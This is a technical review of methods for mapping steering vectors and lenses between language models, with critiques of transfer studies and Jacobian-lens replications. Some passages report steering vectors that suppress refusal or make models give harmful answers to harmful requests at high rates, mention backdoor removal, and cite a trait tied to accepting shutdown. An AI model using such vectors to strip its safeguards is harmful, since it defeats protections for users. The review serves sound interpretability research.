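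Chen and colleagues also fitted a mapping between the chat versions of the two Gemma models and used it to transfer vectors for following formatting instructions. The results were weaker, and no mapped vector did better than its native counterpart. They had excluded special tokens from the fitting data, but made these vectors from the last token of prompts that contained chat markers. They suspect this mismatch weakened the results, though some vectors also came from only about ten pairs of prompts.

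Bello and colleagues likewise mapped Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. They fitted one mapping on ten million tokens of general text, and another, for the chat versions, on a mixture that was one-third chat data. Their table of settings lists layer 20 for both models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger, although they say they prefer to match relative depth.

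The refusal vector was made from 128 ordinary instructions and 128 harmful requests, and each model was steered at a range of strengths. GPT-4.1 judged whether the responses were harmless. The mapped vector had about the same effect as the native one, whichever model it was mapped from. However, each point averages only 15 responses, so at a true rate of 50% the standard error would be 13 percentage points.

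The second test used 13 sets of two-choice questions about traits such as openness and willingness to accept correction. Bello and colleagues steered the 9B model with a native vector and with a mapped one, and measured the propensity for the chosen answer each time (its logit, or raw score, minus that of the alternative). They then correlated the propensities under the two vectors across questions. The average correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

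These correlations don't show that the mapped vectors steer correctly. At strength zero the correlation is 1, because both sets of propensities come from the unsteered model. Suppose the unsteered propensities have a variance of 4 across questions, and each vector adds an unrelated effect with a variance of 0.2. The correlation is then 4/4.2 = 0.95, even though the two vectors' effects are unrelated. Subtracting the unsteered propensities before computing the correlation would fix this. Testing a random vector of the same length would also have shown how high the correlation is by default.

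Another result, which Bello and colleagues present as strong evidence that the two models share features, may be no better than chance. They regressed the decoder vectors of an autoencoder for the 2B model on those of one for the 9B model, using 16,384 vectors from each, and got an error with a norm of 114. If each decoder vector has length 1, as is common, the full set has a norm of 128, and regression on 3,584 columns of unrelated numbers would leave an error of about 113. Separately trained autoencoders also don't list their features in a common order, so the regression paired the vectors arbitrarily. The random matrices in the paper's comparison gave much larger errors, but perhaps only because their entries were larger.

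### Mappings fitted on the behaviour itself

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, used far fewer texts. They transferred steering vectors between the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for 11 concepts, including refusal, happiness and harmfulness. They computed each mapping with a pseudoinverse and included no constant term. In the main experiment, they fitted the mapping on the same 128 to 1,000 contrasting examples that defined each concept.

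For seven of the concepts, the steering vector was the difference between mean states at one layer (layer 13 in the Llama models and 18 in Qwen2). The mapped vectors changed the probability of the chosen answer almost exactly as much as the native ones. For a trait related to accepting shutdown, Llama-2 gave the answer a probability of 33.86% without steering, 60.00% with its own vector, and 59.95% and 59.97% with vectors mapped from the other two models. Across all 42 comparisons, the mapped and native results differed by at most 2.1 percentage points.

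This agreement follows from the algebra. Even if the sizes count pairs, there were at most 2,000 texts per concept, fewer than the 3,584 dimensions of the narrowest model. If the source states are linearly independent, the fitted matrix satisfies Whᵢ = tᵢ for every text. Then

W(mean of positive hᵢ − mean of negative hᵢ) = mean of positive tᵢ − mean of negative tᵢ

The right-hand side is the target's own steering vector. An untrained source model would give the same result if its states were linearly independent. The remaining small differences probably come from rounding.

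For the other four concepts, the steering vector was the main direction of variation among the differences between paired texts. The mapped vector is then a weighted sum of the target model's own differences, so a good result is again unsurprising. This also explains why a harmfulness vector from Qwen2-0.5B made Qwen2-7B produce harmful answers 88% of the time, while the same vector produced them at most 54% of the time in the smaller model. With so few texts, the mapping had effectively rebuilt the vector from the larger model's own states.

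The second experiment is a real test, because Huang and colleagues fitted the mapping on texts for a different concept. These are the percentages of harmful answers to 50 harmful requests:

| Target | Source | No steering | Native vector | Mapping fitted on harmfulness | Mapping fitted on another concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | Qwen2 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 36 |
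| Qwen2 | Llama-2 | 0 | 88 | 90 | 42 |
| Qwen2 | Llama-3.1 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1 | Llama-2 | 4 | 100 | 96 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1 | Qwen2 | 4 | 100 | 98 | 64 |

Every mapped vector had an effect, but five of the six lost at least a third of it. Fear transferred worse. In Llama-3.1, the native vector raised the fear score from 4.86 to 9.28 out of 10, while the mapped vectors raised it to 7.08 and 5.12. In Llama-2, the mapped vectors slightly lowered the score. The seven concepts with two-answer questions transferred better when measured by answer probabilities, but they all share one question format, so a mapping fitted on one concept was already fitted on the format of the others.

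Huang and colleagues report that mappings fitted on another concept failed to move the target in the intended direction in only 17 of 216 cases. But their table has 108 cases with such mappings, and 22 of these are no better than no steering. Sixteen of the 22 failures are among the 42 cases where GPT-4o mini scored open-ended answers. Native vectors also failed on this measure, in 5 of 21 cases, so the mapping doesn't explain all of the failures.

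Two other choices make the results look better. For harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear, Huang and colleagues set the steering strength by hand for each pair of models. From Llama-2 to Qwen2, the strength for harmfulness rose from 4 to 20 when the mapping came from another concept, as one would expect if much of the vector lay in unseen directions. They also used a matrix of random numbers as a control without matching the length of the resulting vectors. The norms they report for such matrices suggest entries with a variance of about 1, which would make the vectors about 60 times longer. Answer probabilities near 50% under this control may only show that such long vectors disrupt the model.

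Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, studied removing backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger phrase) and steering refusal. According to Bello and colleagues, they mostly used a nonlinear autoencoder as the mapping and trained it on the data from which they derived the steering vectors. Their results with affine mappings were mixed or negative, in contrast to the successes above. The nonlinear results were better but need careful interpretation, because a flexible mapping trained on the vectors' own prompts can also learn to reproduce the target model's states for those prompts. A nonlinear mapping f also doesn't turn a steering vector δ into a single vector in the target model, since f(h + δ) − f(h) depends on the state h.

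### What the fitting data covered

| Study | Fitting data | Was the tested behaviour in it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 23 million tokens of web text (Gemma) | Common languages yes, rare ones barely, chat markers no |
| Bello and colleagues | 10 million tokens of general text, or a mixture with chats | Not deliberately |
| Oozeer and colleagues | The data behind the steering vectors | Yes |
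| Huang and colleagues, first test | 128 to 1,000 examples of the concept | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues, second test | A similar number for another concept | Often only its format |

The two studies that used general text had so many tokens that estimation error is probably small for common kinds of text, although rare directions may still be poorly covered. The small fitting sets mostly contained the behaviour that the researchers then tested. Huang and colleagues' second test comes closest to the case that matters for small fitting sets, where a mapping is fitted on a few hundred prompts that don't contain the tested behaviour. Its results were much more variable. Command-V also used a small general set, but it transferred adapters instead of single vectors.

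Chen, Bello, Huang and their colleagues don't vary the number of fitting prompts while holding everything else fixed, so their results don't show how many prompts are enough. They also don't report how much of each steering vector lay in the seen directions.

### Native vectors are unreliable too

We shouldn't expect a mapped vector to work on prompts where the target model's own vector fails. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured how a vector's effect varies between prompts on 40 datasets, using the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They steered each model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a line to its propensity for the answer that shows the intended behaviour, and called the line's slope steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from that behaviour.

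Steerability varied widely between prompts on every dataset, and on several, almost half the prompts had a negative slope. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the intended answer was labelled A or B. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when making the vectors, so balancing alone doesn't remove this bias. For some datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

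Tan and colleagues made each model's vectors separately and fitted no mapping, yet the same datasets tended to be steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. So if mapped vectors work for the same behaviours as native ones, the reason may only be that those behaviours are easy to steer. For example, Tan and colleagues found two distinct groups of prompts in the dataset on preferring short-term rewards, which also had the lowest correlation in Bello and colleagues' test.

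Tan and colleagues also changed the instructions around each question and compared vectors made with and without the change. For each test setting, they divided the slope of the vector made in the other setting by the slope of the vector made in the test setting. They left out cases where the second slope was below 0.25, because dividing by a value near zero gives mostly noise. A similar threshold would have removed the Polish result from Chen and colleagues' summary.

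More recent work also shows that a steering vector can perform only slightly better than a random one. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* steered a model on maths problems in 12 languages. Average accuracy was 65.87% with vectors for the problem's own language, 62.43% with random vectors of the same length, and 62.10% with vectors for the most distant language. All three kinds of vector went through the same selection procedure. Comparing the own-language vectors only with an unsteered model would not have shown how much of any gain depended on their direction.

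### A protocol for testing transfer

1. Choose the behaviours, the test prompts and the measure of success before fitting the mapping.
2. Keep the prompts that define each steering vector out of the fitting set, and exclude at least some of the behaviours from it altogether.
3. Make a native vector in the target from the same contrasting prompts, and check that it works.
4. Map the source vector, record its length and its share in the seen directions, then scale all the vectors to the same length.
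5. Steer with the mapped, native and random vectors at several strengths, including zero and negative values.
6. Score every test prompt separately, and measure side effects on unrelated prompts.

If a native vector fails to steer its behaviour, the researcher should report that behaviour separately and leave it out of any ratio. It also helps to make two native vectors from separate halves of the contrasting prompts. If their effects differ as much as those of the native and mapped vectors, the mapping may not have caused any loss.

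Steering with twenty or more random vectors shows how large an effect arises without the right direction. A single one isn't enough, because some random vectors will affect the behaviour by chance. A stricter control is a mapped vector for a different behaviour, since the output of a mapping tends to lie along directions that the target model uses heavily. Murphy and Brostow also steer with vectors from a mapping fitted on shuffled pairs. If the models are variants of one base model, the researcher should test the unmapped vector as well. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors directly between base models and their fine-tuned versions, and in most cases the vectors still improved maths performance.

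Comparing mapped vectors with both random and native ones also makes it easier to judge the form of the mapping. In Puri and colleagues' tests on Llama, rotated vectors scored an average of 5.6 points below native ones across layers on a measure of how faithfully the output followed the concept. Vectors mapped by linear regression improved on random ones less consistently than rotated vectors did.

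A mapped vector may point in a slightly wrong direction and need a higher steering strength to have the same effect as the native one. The researcher can choose the best strength for each vector, including the random ones, on separate validation prompts. Plotting success against side effects is better still. If a mapped vector produces as many refusals of harmful requests as the native one, but also makes the model refuse twice as many harmless ones, it hasn't transferred cleanly. Next-token loss on ordinary text can reveal more general damage to the model.

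For a fair comparison on individual prompts, let mᵢ(α, v) be the propensity on prompt i with vector v at strength α. The quantity to compare is the change

Δᵢ(α, v) = mᵢ(α, v) − mᵢ(0, v)

The average of Δᵢ shows whether the vector works overall. The correlation between the changes produced by the mapped and native vectors shows whether they affect the same prompts. If the native vector has the intended effect on 60% of prompts and the mapped one on 57%, the mapping has preserved most of the native vector's effect. With 50 prompts, this three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

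To test a transferred probe, the researcher compares it with a probe trained on the target and one trained on shuffled labels, using prompts held out from training. AUROC shows whether the direction transferred because it doesn't depend on the threshold, whereas accuracy also depends on the constant b′. If AUROC is much higher than accuracy, a few labelled target examples may be enough to correct the threshold without refitting the mapping.

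### Shared directions and shared computation

If vectors for several behaviours pass this protocol, and some of those behaviours were absent from the fitting set, the two models probably share a set of directions that one linear mapping can match up. This is more informative than success on a single behaviour, because behaviours that each transfer under their own mapping may still need different matrices. However, 13 behaviours test at most 13 directions of a source state with 2,304 dimensions, so any other mapping that agrees along those directions would also pass.

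Steering also does not test how the source model arrived at its state, because all the computation after the intervention takes place in the target. One model might detect harmful requests from particular words, and another from the purpose of the whole conversation. If refusal then corresponds to matching directions in both models, a steering vector transfers between them even though they would refuse different requests.

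Chen and colleagues transferred autoencoder features from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. One feature in the small model reduced the activity of an attention head, a component that brings in information from other token positions. After transfer, the feature still reduced the activity of a head in the larger model, but it also made another head more active.

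## Mappings between layers of one model

Mappings between two layers of the same model avoid several of the problems above. Token positions match, the widths are equal, and both layers add to the same running sum, so even copying a state unchanged is a reasonable mapping. Researchers mostly use these mappings as lenses, which convert a middle-layer state into a ranked list of tokens by passing it through the model's output step. The matrix can be fitted to paired states. Because the layers in between belong to one network, researchers can also differentiate through them to measure how the later state responds to small changes in the earlier one, and use the result as the matrix. The two methods need very different numbers of prompts and can produce different tokens from the same state.

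### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

A model turns its last hidden state into next-token probabilities by normalising it and multiplying it by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In 2020, a blogger known as nostalgebraist applied the same two steps to earlier states of GPT-2:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The last state is the earlier state plus everything the later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens amounts to setting those additions to zero. Its mapping is the identity (W = I, b = 0). It has no fitted parameters, so all of its error is approximation error.

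Belrose and colleagues write that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but not on several other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token rather than a plausible next token. The lens is also biased towards some tokens regardless of the text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

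There are two likely causes. The later layers' additions aren't zero on average, and the directions in which the states vary most change from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for both with an affine mapping for each layer l:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h + b_l))

Belrose and colleagues trained A_l and b_l to minimise the KL divergence between the final layer's next-token distribution and the lens's. Unlike squared error, this loss does not penalise errors in directions that don't affect the output. The training target is the model's own prediction, not the true next token, so predicting text better than the model does would not reduce the loss.

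Each mapping started as the identity and trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, about 65.5 million tokens in total. For most models, the text came from data the model's developers had set aside during training. On a separate sample of 16.4 million tokens of the same kind, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias towards particular tokens. With this much training data, estimation error should be small for ordinary text.

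Belrose and colleagues also applied each layer's mapping to the states of other layers in Pythia-12B. The loss rose only modestly for nearby layers, and it rose more when the covariances of the two layers' states were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). Mappings fitted on a layer with a few very high-variance coordinates did particularly badly on layers without such coordinates.

The second test applied a lens fitted on LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA. It kept the lens's mappings but used Vicuna's own W_U. On general text, the transferred lens's KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens fitted on Vicuna itself, and on chat conversations there was no significant difference. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the relation between the layers very little. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of a change of data, because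 both lenses were fitted on general text and neither was compared with one fitted on conversations.

### Replacing the fit with a derivative

The Jacobian lens involves no fit to paired states. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), a team at Anthropic, introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To build the lens for layer l, they:

1. run a prompt of 128 tokens through the model and store the hidden states
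2. take a source position t and a position t′ that is the same or later, and compute the Jacobian ∂h_final,t′/∂h_l,t
3. average these matrices over all such pairs of positions
4. average the results over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text.

The entry in row i and column j of the Jacobian is the change in coordinate i of the final state per unit of a very small change in coordinate j of the earlier state. In one formula, the lens matrix is

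J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t], averaged over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

To read a new state, one multiplies it by J_l and applies the model's own output step:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

Backpropagation computes one row of the matrix at a time, so a model of width 1,024 needs 1,024 backward passes per prompt. These passes cover all the layers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues differentiated the second-to-last layer's states instead, because including the last layer sometimes made the lists of tokens noisier.

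The Jacobian is averaged over many contexts to keep the model's general tendency to say a word when a concept is present in its state. The Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects how that prompt uses the concept.

Averaging also removes effects that differ between contexts, even if they are strong in each one. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has two directions. Changes along the first always affect the output in the same way. Changes along the second have an equally large effect, but its sign flips between contexts, so it averages to zero and disappears from J_l. If the first direction has variance 0.01 and the second has variance 1, the lens detects only the first, which holds about 1% of the variance of the states. The lens would then be useless for reconstructing states, even though it correctly identifies the one direction with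 a consistent effect.

### Why ten prompts can be enough

In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of prompts used to fit the Jacobian lens from 1 to 1,000. With as few as 10 prompts, it beat the logit and tuned lenses at finding concepts that the model was known to use on the way to an answer. More prompts improved it only modestly. Restricting the kind of text, or leaving out the first few tokens of each prompt, didn't help noticeably.

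Ten prompts of 128 tokens provide at most 1,280 states, too few to determine a least-squares mapping in a model with several thousand dimensions. The Jacobian avoids this limit because it measures the effect of changing a state in every direction, including directions along which the recorded states never vary. More prompts of the same kind therefore only reduce the noise in the lens's average Jacobian.

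However, derivatives describe only small changes around the states the model reached on those prompts. If the later layers respond nonlinearly, the average derivative still depends on which prompts the researcher chose, as a regression slope does.

### When the two methods agree

A classical result, Stein's lemma, connects the average derivative with least squares. Suppose the later state is a function f(h) of the earlier one, and h has a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ. Then

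E[∂f/∂h] = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹ = W*

where W* is the matrix that least squares would find with unlimited examples. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) derive the result for the Jacobian lens in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. If p is the probability density of h, integration by parts gives

E[∂f/∂h] = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ], where s(h) = ∇ log p(h)

For a Gaussian with mean μ, s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and substituting this gives the lemma. For any other smooth density, s(h) has an extra part r(h), and the two matrices differ by

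W* − E[∂f/∂h] = E[(f(h) − E f(h)) r(h)ᵀ]

The function f(x) = x³ shows how large the difference can be. The three distributions below all have mean 0 and variance 1/3:

| Distribution of x | Average derivative | Least-squares slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Two tight clusters, at −0.58 and 0.58 | 1 | 0.33 |

The least-squares slope can also be much larger than the average derivative. If x lies close to −1 or +1 and f is nearly a step function that jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, the slope is about 1, but the average derivative is almost 0 because a small change in x never carries it across the step.

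The lemma doesn't strictly apply, because hidden states aren't Gaussian and because, as Gurnee and colleagues note, the output depends on more than the state at one position. Suppose the final state is x + z, where x is the earlier state and attention brings in z from another position. If x and z both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 in the fitting texts, the least-squares slope is 1.8, because x helps to predict z, while the derivative with respect to x is 1. This difference remains even if everything is Gaussian and linear.

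On new texts where x and z are unrelated, the best slope falls to 1, which matches the derivative but not the old least-squares mapping. The earlier correlation between x and z doesn't affect the derivative, which measures only the effect of changing x. This is an advantage for claims about a model's processing, although a derivative cannot establish what x represents.

For prediction on the original texts, least squares is always at least as good. Let J̄ be the average Jacobian, and let y and h be the centred later and earlier states. The squared error of the Jacobian mapping is

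E‖J̄h − y‖² = E‖W*h − y‖² + E‖(J̄ − W*)h‖²

The first term is the usual approximation error, and the second is the extra error from using the average derivative. Yan and colleagues measured the nonlinear and non-Gaussian parts of the error in Qwen3-8B and found that both shrink as the source layer gets closer to the end of the model. This may explain why the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the early layers. But their formula for the total error uses the squared size of W* − J̄ without weighting it by how much the states vary in each direction, so their totals are only rough estimates.

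### Lenses that skip to the answer

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompts in which the model must work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the next token. In one prompt, the model has to identify Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens produced "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red", but gave only meaningless fragments in earlier layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from an early layer onward, and "Mars" appeared lower in its list, if at all.

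The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six kinds of prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and associations and large for the other four, including arithmetic and poetry. The tuned lens came last overall and found almost nothing on two kinds, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction. This is better evidence than the lists of tokens because it tests whether the model uses the direction. The team that invented the Jacobian lens also designed the tests, so independent results matter.

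The order reversed when the score was agreement with the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network, behind the logit lens. This is unsurprising because the tuned lens is trained on that measure.

In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant term, b_l. Its matrix was close to the identity there, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed b_l, its predictions became almost the same as the logit lens's. Researchers who looked only at the tuned lens's loss could mistake the effect of b_l, which is the same for every input, for information in the state.

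In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains why regression skips ahead to the results of later computation. A state that contains "Mars" usually leads to later states that contain "red", so a regression learns to map one to the other. The Jacobian measures the effect of adding slightly more "Mars", which is too little to trigger the later computation that produces "red". For the same reason, the Jacobian lens may miss concepts that later layers treat as all or nothing, as with the step function.

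The two lenses also have different targets, which may be part of the explanation. The Jacobian lens covers effects on later positions, whereas the tuned lens predicts only the next token. Nanda points out that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests. A regression from earlier-layer states to the average of the final-layer states at later positions would help separate the effect of the target from that of using derivatives.

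Gurnee and colleagues also built a template lens, which has the advantage of working for words that the model splits into several tokens. For each of about 12,700 words w, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word without using it. They recorded the model's states at the end of each passage and calculated

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average state for word w, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for all the passages. If g(h) is the probability that the next word is w, Stein's lemma makes t_w an estimate of the average derivative of g, up to a constant factor. The template lens is thus a regression-like approximation to the Jacobian lens.

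This method performed about as well as the Jacobian lens on single-token concepts. On one prompt it gave "photosynthesis", where the Jacobian lens could only give the fragment "phot". But it sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers too, as one would expect if the assumptions behind Stein's lemma fail there. It also needs a few hundred forward passes per word, or millions for the whole vocabulary. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses the ordinary lens's scores to propose first tokens and then extends them to whole phrases. The paper also mentions the R-lens, which changes how derivatives pass back through the network in order to improve readings in early layers.

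### What agreement between two halves measures

An engineering analysis posted on an online forum in 2026 examined how quickly the average settles in GPT-2 medium, a model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters. It computed Jacobians on short Wikipedia passages and compared two averages, A and B, from sets with no passage in common. Each average equals the average over unlimited passages, J*, plus its own error:

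J_A − J_B = (J* + E_A) − (J* + E_B) = E_A − E_B

J* cancels when J_B is subtracted from J_A, so the difference measures estimation error even when J* is unknown. If the two sets are equally large and their errors are independent, the typical error of the combined average is half the distance between J_A and J_B.

The relative error fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, and was about four times larger at layer 4 than at layer 20. At that rate, layer 4 needs 16 times as many prompts as layer 20 to reach the same error. An error that follows 1/√n keeps falling past about 100 prompts, where the analysis puts saturation, and going from 100 to 1,000 prompts would reduce it by a factor of 3.2. The benefit to the user probably does level off, once the top tokens stop changing.

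Two halves can agree closely even when the lens is badly wrong, because comparing them cancels J*, whether or not J* describes the later layers well. In the example with a sign that flips between contexts, both halves would show no effect for the second direction, although it has a strong effect in every context. Both halves also consist of Wikipedia text, so their agreement is not evidence that the lens works on code or conversations. A programming error that affects both halves would also cancel.

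Measuring approximation error requires changing the model's states and comparing the results with the lens's predictions. Murphy and Brostow did this in 19 language models before transferring anything between them. At middle depth, they added the lens's direction for a word to the states, scaled to the length of a typical state, and measured how the log-probabilities of other words changed. The measured and predicted changes had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 for shuffled words. The average derivative is therefore informative even for large changes, but it misses much of what the later layers do.

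The forum analysis also found that the raw Jacobian lens predicted the next token less well than the logit lens on GPT-2 medium. Some directions in J_l amplified their input about ten times as much as the copied part of the state did, which favoured punctuation and grammatical words. Replacing J_l with J_l + λI improved predictions at every layer. At layer 12, the score rose to 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

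Adding λI to J_l blends the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, since (J_l + λI)h = J_l h + λh, whereas ridge regression shrinks a matrix towards zero. When λ is very large, the blend becomes the logit lens, so improvement up to the logit lens's level is expected. Only the 0.019 improvement beyond that level suggests that the blend is better than either lens alone, and it comes from one layer of one small model in an analysis with samples as small as 32. The improvement is also in next-token prediction, so it doesn't show that adding λI helps to find intermediate concepts.

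### A failed replication on GPT-2

Another forum project tested the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small, also by next-token prediction. Its author checked the code by replacing J_l with the identity, which reproduced the logit lens exactly, and by comparing the derivatives with the effects of small changes in the real network. The author then recorded the rank that each lens gave to the model's top-ranked token on each of 60 held-out prompts.

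The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, both with J_l averaged over 30 sequences and with 150. With 150 sequences, its median rank at the first of these layers was 11,184, while the logit lens's ranks in the 30-sequence test ranged from 1 to 43 across the layers. Using five times as much data made so little difference that estimation error is unlikely to be the main cause of the Jacobian lens's worse results.

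The choice of token positions mattered more than the number of sequences. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence reduced the average median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 reduced it to 408. The first few states in a sequence are often unusual, so they may have distorted the average. Even so, the Jacobian lens performed worse at every layer under all three settings.

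In one variant, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l made the lens win at 7 of the 11 layers, but its top prediction across all 60 prompts was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries mostly belonged to two coordinates already known to have extreme values in GPT-2. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can get a good median rank by favouring them whatever the state contains.

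The constant that both lenses share in the output step also favours common tokens, with a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing it at the first layer worsened the median rank from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so random ordering would give a median rank near 25,000. The Jacobian lens's much worse result suggests that it was favouring the wrong tokens, not just missing information. These rank scores need a baseline that always predicts the most frequent tokens.

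The project also scored tokens up to five positions ahead, where the Jacobian lens might have had an advantage. The Jacobian lens lost there too, by 8 to 9 nats of log-probability on GPT-2 small and by 5.0 to 7.3 nats on GPT-2 medium. The author concluded that the gap widens with model size, but these figures are smaller for the larger model. The gap between near and distant tokens did grow in GPT-2 medium. The project also counts one win for the Jacobian lens among the 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, but the reported ranks (221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens) would make that a narrow loss.

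Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was worst at next-token prediction. The replication doesn't test the main claim, because it didn't measure whether the lens finds an intermediate concept. Belrose and colleagues' comparison with GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT indicates that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Still, the replication shows that the Jacobian lens doesn't improve every kind of reading on every model, and that more data won't necessarily fix this.

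### Larger open models

Nanda's review includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, which he did with two junior researchers after Anthropic shared a draft of the paper. They averaged over 25 prompts of 128 tokens and left out the first four positions. They wrote new prompts because not all of the original ones were suitable for this model.

| Type of prompt | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
| --- | --- |
| Multilingual | Replicated for reading concepts and for changing them |
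| Typos | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success after reading examples |
| Facts in several steps | Swapping in the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Poetry | Not replicated |
| Arithmetic | Not replicated |

Nanda suggests that experimental mistakes or the model's weaker abilities could explain the failures. He suspects that the multi-step factual questions were too easy. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that changing one partly changes the other. Overall, he finds the evidence for the paper's central claim persuasive and expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

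He reads the paper's results as showing that 10 prompts work almost as well as 1,000 and that even one gives decent results. He also tried four prompts on a model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight high-end GPUs. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, though he didn't check it thoroughly.

Yan and colleagues obtained a larger gain by averaging only the pairs of positions where the Jacobian was largest, using 200 Wikipedia examples on Qwen3-8B. They counted how often a known intermediate concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens, over all layers and positions. The average count over six tasks was 18.7 with all the pairs, 22.1 with the largest 20%, and 16.5 with the largest 1%. The best share to keep could differ for other models or tasks.

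### Carrying lens vectors from one model to another

Murphy and Brostow treat each token's row in W_U J_l as a vector in the space of layer l and call it the token's J-lens vector. It is the direction in which a small change most raises the token's score, on average over contexts. The examples for a cross-model mapping are then words instead of prompts, so the two models don't need to process the same text. Murphy and Brostow used 256 Wikipedia passages to compute most models' Jacobians, and the number of examples for the mapping depended only on how many words the models shared.

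Murphy and Brostow's split by word stem, described earlier, prevents the simplest kind of leak, but synonyms can still end up on both sides of it. For tests with image classifiers, which had far fewer class names, they also removed words with closely related meanings from the fitting set.

The lens uses a J-lens vector like a probe, while steering adds it to a state. A rotation has the advantage that the same rule works for both uses. Murphy and Brostow also argue that angles between these vectors are meaningful because the models normalise each state before every layer, so a change of coordinates that stretches the states, unlike a rotation, would alter the output.

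That fixes the angles within each model, but the angles may still differ between models. In late layers, debiased CKA between the J-lens vectors of different model families was 0.78. It was 0.64 for the rows of W_U alone, and 0.57 when each model kept its trained W_U but had random weights in its layers. A large part of the similarity therefore comes from the output step, and the rest from what the layers learned.

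In late layers, the steering effects of mapped vectors correlated with those of the target's own vectors at 0.72 for a rotation and 0.78 for ridge regression, somewhat lower than at middle depth. A ridge mapping fitted only to the rows of W_U reached 0.68 at both middle and late depth, measured against steering with the target's own rows. In earlier layers, about 20 to 33% of the way through the model, the same approach reached only 0.44 to 0.48, compared with 0.85 to 0.86 for J-lens vectors. The Jacobian therefore adds most in the earlier layers, which are furthest from the output.

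Some mappings also worked between different kinds of model. Murphy and Brostow rotated vectors from language models into Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images. For example, the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" made the model report an elephant in a photograph of a dog. When they changed only half of an image that contained two dogs, the model named the new object only in that half in 92% of tests, compared with 100% when they used the model's own vectors.

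Transfer into image classifiers that had never processed text was much weaker. A rotated vector from a language model had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and about two thirds of that effect was shared with related classes. Image models trained without labels or text didn't align with language models in this way, although their hidden states did.

The main experiments cover only single-token words and models without chat training, and none of them tests a mapping between language models fitted on just a few dozen words. They also measure how well the mapping preserves a vector, not how similarly the two models behave. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own vector for the same word, the effects on other words correlated at only 0.44 to 0.45 between models.
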